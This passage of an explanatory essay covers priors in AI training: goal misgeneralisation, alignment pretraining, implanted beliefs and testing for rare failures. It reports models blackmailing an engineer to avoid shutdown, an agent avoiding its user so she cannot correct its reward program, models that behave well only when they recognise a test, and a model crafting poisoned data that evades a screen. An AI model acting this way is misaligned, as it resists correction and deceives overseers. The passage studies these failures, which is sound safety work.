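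| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | asks | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | asks | 1 | 0.1 |

A designer who doesn't know the right prior can err toward making the agent too suspicious, because the worst result is an unnecessary question to the human, while too little suspicion can lead to disaster. She can tell from the human's answers whether the agent is asking too often.

The questions may also become rarer. For the pessimistic imitator, the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so that probability must shrink towards zero. But it could shrink slowly. If it were one over the square root of the number of steps so far, the sum would still be finite, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

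This demands much less than a prior that fits the world, and it seems the right aim where the agent can safely pause. A pilot in cloud cannot, and neither can a forager in a famine. The human who answers may also know no more about droughts than the agent does. And the agent must believe that asking is safe. If it had a dogmatic prior in which hell follows any request for help, it would never ask, so the designer would have to build the pause into the system from outside.

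The designer must also be able to notice the mistake. Refusals are easy to see, but the robot in the shower reports excellent rewards, so its mistake is harder to notice. Even a visible mistake can be corrected only if the agent allows it. In the world of rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that judges all its plans by its present reward program and foresees that a new program would change its behaviour. It has no incentive to tamper with the program, but it avoids the user so that she cannot correct the program. A version that plans as if its program would never change neither avoids her nor seeks her out. An agent that aims to learn her intentions, and whose prior leads it to trust her, goes to her as soon as it can.

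All these designs assume that someone can write down the prior and calculate with it. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator requires far too much computation to run, and they left open how to approximate it. A developer who trains a neural network usually doesn't write down a prior over hypotheses about the world.

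## Priors that training gives to neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its developer chooses a general layout and a set of examples, and a training procedure gradually changes the parameters until the network's outputs match the examples well. The developer never assigns a probability to "the berries are safe" or "leaving the routine leads to hell". But the finished network still has to produce some output for each new case, and the examples often don't determine which one.

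Inductive bias is whatever makes training arrive at one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. Suppose someone trains a network to sort photographs of berries into safe and deadly. In the photographs, every deadly berry is red and round, and every safe one is blue and oval. A rule about colour and a rule about shape both sort them perfectly, but the two rules would classify a blue, round berry differently, and none of the photographs shows one.

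Her choices affect this bias, though she usually can't predict exactly how. Many image networks detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, so they easily learn rules that ignore where the berry is. The training procedure also reaches some rules in fewer steps than others. And a network that has already learned to sort a million objects by colour will probably use colour again.

Developers of language models first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they teach it to act as a helpful assistant. What the model learned in pretraining serves as its prior in post-training, much as a Bayesian's posterior on Monday serves as her prior on Tuesday.

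### The mouse that goes to the corner

Training can produce the wrong goal as easily as the wrong rule. Lauro Langosco, Rohin Shah and their colleagues named this problem "goal misgeneralisation" in 2022. The agent is still skilful in a new situation but uses its skill to pursue a goal its designer did not intend.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns one point for reaching cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" require the same moves. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one training maze in 100, and a mouse heading for the corner never passes it on the way. A skilled cheese-seeker then averages 1 point in training, and a skilled corner-seeker averages 0.99. In later mazes where the cheese is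 never in the corner, the cheese-seeker still averages 1 and the corner-seeker gets 0.

Training rarely reaches the best possible average score, so suppose it may stop at any policy that scores within ε of it. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals require different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly. That policy, a corner-seeker, loses at most one point in each maze where the required behavior differs and gets the best possible score in the rest, so its average is at most α below the best. Whether training actually produces a corner-seeker depends on the inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

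A Bayesian learner comparing "the cheese gives the point" with "the corner gives the point" would do better here. A single point earned at cheese far from the corner would refute the second hypothesis, and about 100 in 10,000 mazes would offer a chance to earn one. Ordinary training raises the average score through small changes rather than by refuting hypotheses, and getting those rare mazes right can raise the average by only 0.01. A mouse that already runs to the corner may also seldom reach cheese elsewhere, so, like the forager who avoids berries, it collects little evidence against its habit.

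Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of mazes that separated the two goals from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mix, agents kept pursuing the corner until the share reached about 10%. The threshold was similar in a task where agents collected keys to open chests and could learn to collect far more keys than needed. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco's group had earlier found that 2% was enough in a game about reaching a coin, though they did not try smaller shares. A designer therefore can't rely on one safe percentage for every task.

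### Training on the worst cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an alternative in which an adversary chooses the training mazes. The adversary looks for mazes where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is high. A corner-seeker has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese is reachable but not in the corner, so the adversary gives it more and more of these mazes. Its average score then collapses, and training pushes it strongly to change.

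They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score is within ε of the best in every possible mix of mazes. If the adversary looked for low scores instead of high regret, it could fill training with mazes that have no route to the cheese. Every policy scores 0 in those mazes, so they would teach the mouse nothing about its goal.

In the corner task, every worst-case method the researchers tried produced cheese-seekers when 1% of the mazes separated the goals, and some did so at lower percentages. One adversary could only repeat mazes that had come up at random, so it had few separating mazes to repeat when they were very rare. Another adversary also made small random changes to mazes. When the researchers gave it the true best score for each maze, it kept agents on the intended goal in all three tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000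 separated the goals. When they also let it move the cheese away from the corner, it could succeed even if the original mix contained no separating mazes.

However, the true best score is usually unknown. In the keys task, the maze-changing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the highest score any agent had reached so far. Agents seldom scored well by luck in the separating levels, where chests were scarce, so the estimates understated the regret from failing there.

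Worst-case training does not require the designer to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. But the designer must be able to generate situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior, and the reward in those situations must be correct. A simulator without droughts can't train a foraging agent to handle one. If the reward sensor reads too high in the shower, an adversary that relies on the sensor will count time spent anywhere else as a mistake.

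### Changing what a model reads about AI

For a language model, the rival generalisations may concern the character of the assistant it has to play. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that a model entering post-training could settle on an assistant that shares its developers' aims or on one that only pretends to share them. Either character could give the answers that training rewards, so the result may depend on the text about AI in the model's earlier training data.

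In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave the models short scenarios and asked them to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as resisting a shutdown.

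| What the model read | Misaligned choices in scenarios that the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents covered each scenario in the first column thousands of times, so a model could do well there by remembering the documents. The fall from 40% to 6% in the second column is better evidence of a general change. But those scenarios also came from writing about AI safety and offered two options. Choosing the well-behaved option is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

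The difference persisted after post-training. When the prompt also told the assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain if that text only gave it a worse prior. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

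In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why some earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude models had blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. These models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In support of this, they found that misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

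Researchers gave an older model several kinds of extra training and used three tests to measure how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
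| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

One interpretation of these results is that a bare refusal fits many hypotheses about the assistant, such as that it cares about the engineer or that it has learned to ignore compromising emails in stories of this type. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits fewer of them. The quality of the explanations also mattered. Misbehaviour was 1% when Claude rewrote the advice to agree better with its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and 19% when the researchers left out this step.

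Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would survive rewards for something else. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating.

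### When later training disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined that kind of conflict. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk may follow the Charter, whose rules cover qualifications and turns but not price, or choose the cheapest crew. Between pretraining and the final training, they trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter and another on the same amount about clerks who save money.

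Both models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. In later cases where the two choices differed, the first model followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest option 92% of the time. The examples were equally likely under either motive, so the earlier documents determined the outcome, just as a Bayesian prior does when the likelihood ratio is 1.

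The researchers then repeated the final training with 164 (2%) of the 8,192 examples changed to favour the opposite motive. The first model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the second saved money only 46% of the time.

A Bayesian would also have changed her mind. Suppose she was 99.9% sure that clerks follow the Charter, and each conflicting example was nine times as likely if their motive is to save money. After four such examples, she would favour saving money by more than six to one. The other 8,028 examples would not matter, because they fit both motives. A prior can choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well without being strong enough to withstand evidence against it. This may help a designer who has made a mistake in her documents, because a few good examples can correct it. But a few bad examples can undo the prior just as easily, and she may not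 notice them.

Training also differs from Bayesian updating because the timing of the data can matter. Bayes' rule gives the same result in whatever order the evidence arrives. Before post-training, Tice and colleagues trained one model on documents about well-behaved AIs throughout, and another on about a tenth as many, added only in the last 1% of training. After post-training, the first model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%.

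The training method also matters. Baines and colleagues found that documents about the Charter raised Charter-following by 34 percentage points when another model then learned the job by imitating examples, but by only 8 points when it learned by reinforcement learning without writing out its reasoning. The reinforcement learning tasks still gave no reason to prefer saving money to following the Charter. In some runs where a model wrote out its reasoning, it quoted the Charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

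A network also may not apply the same belief everywhere. In conversation, the model that had seen the 164 conflicting examples endorsed the Charter about as often as the model that had not, even though it mostly ignored the Charter at work. A Bayesian uses the same credence in a hypothesis for every decision, but a single setting of a network's parameters may produce one disposition in conversation and another at work. The network also contains no list of rejected hypotheses and their remaining credences, so a guardrail that relies on the most pessimistic plausible theory would have to get its theories from somewhere else.

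Most of the results from the Charter experiments come from a single training run in a simple invented world, and the leading companies may have better methods than the ones Baines and colleagues could copy from public sources.

### Whether implanted beliefs last

A designer might want to give a model a particular factual belief, such as that the berry is deadly in a drought, rather than a motive. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how firmly a model holds such a belief. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter language model. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

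The model used these beliefs in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, it could apply the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Most of the beliefs also survived when the researchers told the model that its training had included a falsehood, and when a second AI argued against them over four rounds of conversation. Stating the same facts in the model's instructions worked much less well, because the model used them in its tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise in which training prepares a model to accept facts stated in its prompt. This worked better than stating the facts to an ordinary model, but the model still abandoned the beliefs when someone kept challenging them.

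The documents were least effective when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could recognise the claim as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that made the claim. Pretraining had supplied so much evidence for the correct law that 40,000 documents could not easily outweigh it.

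Ordinary text probably contains little about most rare conditions, so a designer may find it fairly easy to implant a belief about them. But the method also works for false beliefs, and if she is wrong about droughts, the model may defend her mistake as strongly as it would the truth. Resistance to argument also differs from resistance to later training. Slocum and colleagues did not examine resistance to later training here, and such training overturned the Charter model's behaviour with 164 examples.

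It can also be hard to establish that a model believes something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is about as difficult as checking whether it holds any other belief. The model may be playing a role, or it may treat the claim as true only in some contexts.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

The designer wants her training to affect the model's behavior in cases she can't show it. Two of the Charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents, but the final examples didn't involve them. The documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described the clauses without showing an AI applying them. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language and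 trained models on examples that used only half of its unusual rules. As this training went on, the models followed the other half less often.

Experience with models in public use also gives grounds for doubt. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside networks, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The ethical advice did reduce misbehaviour in tests quite unlike the training conversations, but Lindsey's report suggests that such successes are not yet dependable.

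In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods and data to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures substantially, and the improvement extended to tests the agents had not used and to larger models. Anthropic cautions that such tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

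Training on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes also makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that training on text about well-behaved AIs did not prevent it. Developers screen their training data for harmful examples, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a screen can miss some. The researchers told a Claude model to write data that would pass a screen and still make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. Passing a screen therefore doesn't prove that data will leave a good prior intact. The data came from a deliberate search, so the result doesn't show how often such examples occur by accident.

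### Tests for conditions that rarely occur

A test helps judge an installed prior only if good and bad priors would give different results. Suppose an auditor has two Charter models, one trained with the 164 conflicting examples and one without, and doesn't know which is which. Talking to them won't help her much, because both endorse the Charter at about the same rate. She can instead pick one and give it a case in which the Charter conflicts with the cheapest price. The model trained without the conflicting examples is about seven times as likely to follow the Charter (90% against 13%), so three such results in a row favour that model by about 330 to 1, if the cases are independent. When a deciding condition is rare in ordinary use, an auditor can learn far more by constructing it than by waiting for it, because random testing for a very rare failure would take too long, as it did with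 aircraft software.

A constructed test loses much of its value once developers train on cases like it. A low rate of misbehaviour could then mean that the model behaves well in general, or only in situations resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on scenarios similar to their tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in a separate, broader audit. They consider such training risky because it can hide a problem without removing it. Training on the advice about ethical dilemmas improved results on both the tests and the broader audit. Because that advice looked so different from the tests, a good result on them was stronger evidence of a general change.

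In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could actually escape human control "dangerous inputs". A developer can't safely test a model in such a situation, so she has to use an imitation, which the model may recognise. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a model that showed no misalignment in tests because it recognised that they were tests.

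If a model always recognises imitations of the real situation and misbehaves only in the real one, good behaviour in any number of tests has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a well-behaved model would pass them too. But tests can expose such a model even if the imitations are imperfect. If each imitation had a 1 in 20 chance of fooling the model into misbehaving, the model would have less than a 5% chance of passing 60 independent tests. The developer still needs some way to know how often the imitations are convincing, and the tests may not be independent, since a model that recognises one imitation will probably recognise others like it.

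Developers can also look for signs of recognition or bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so his team tries to examine the network's internal activity directly. Such methods may reveal a disposition that a test doesn't trigger, but developers still have to know what to look for. If nobody has thought of the drought, they won't simulate it or search the network for a plan about it.
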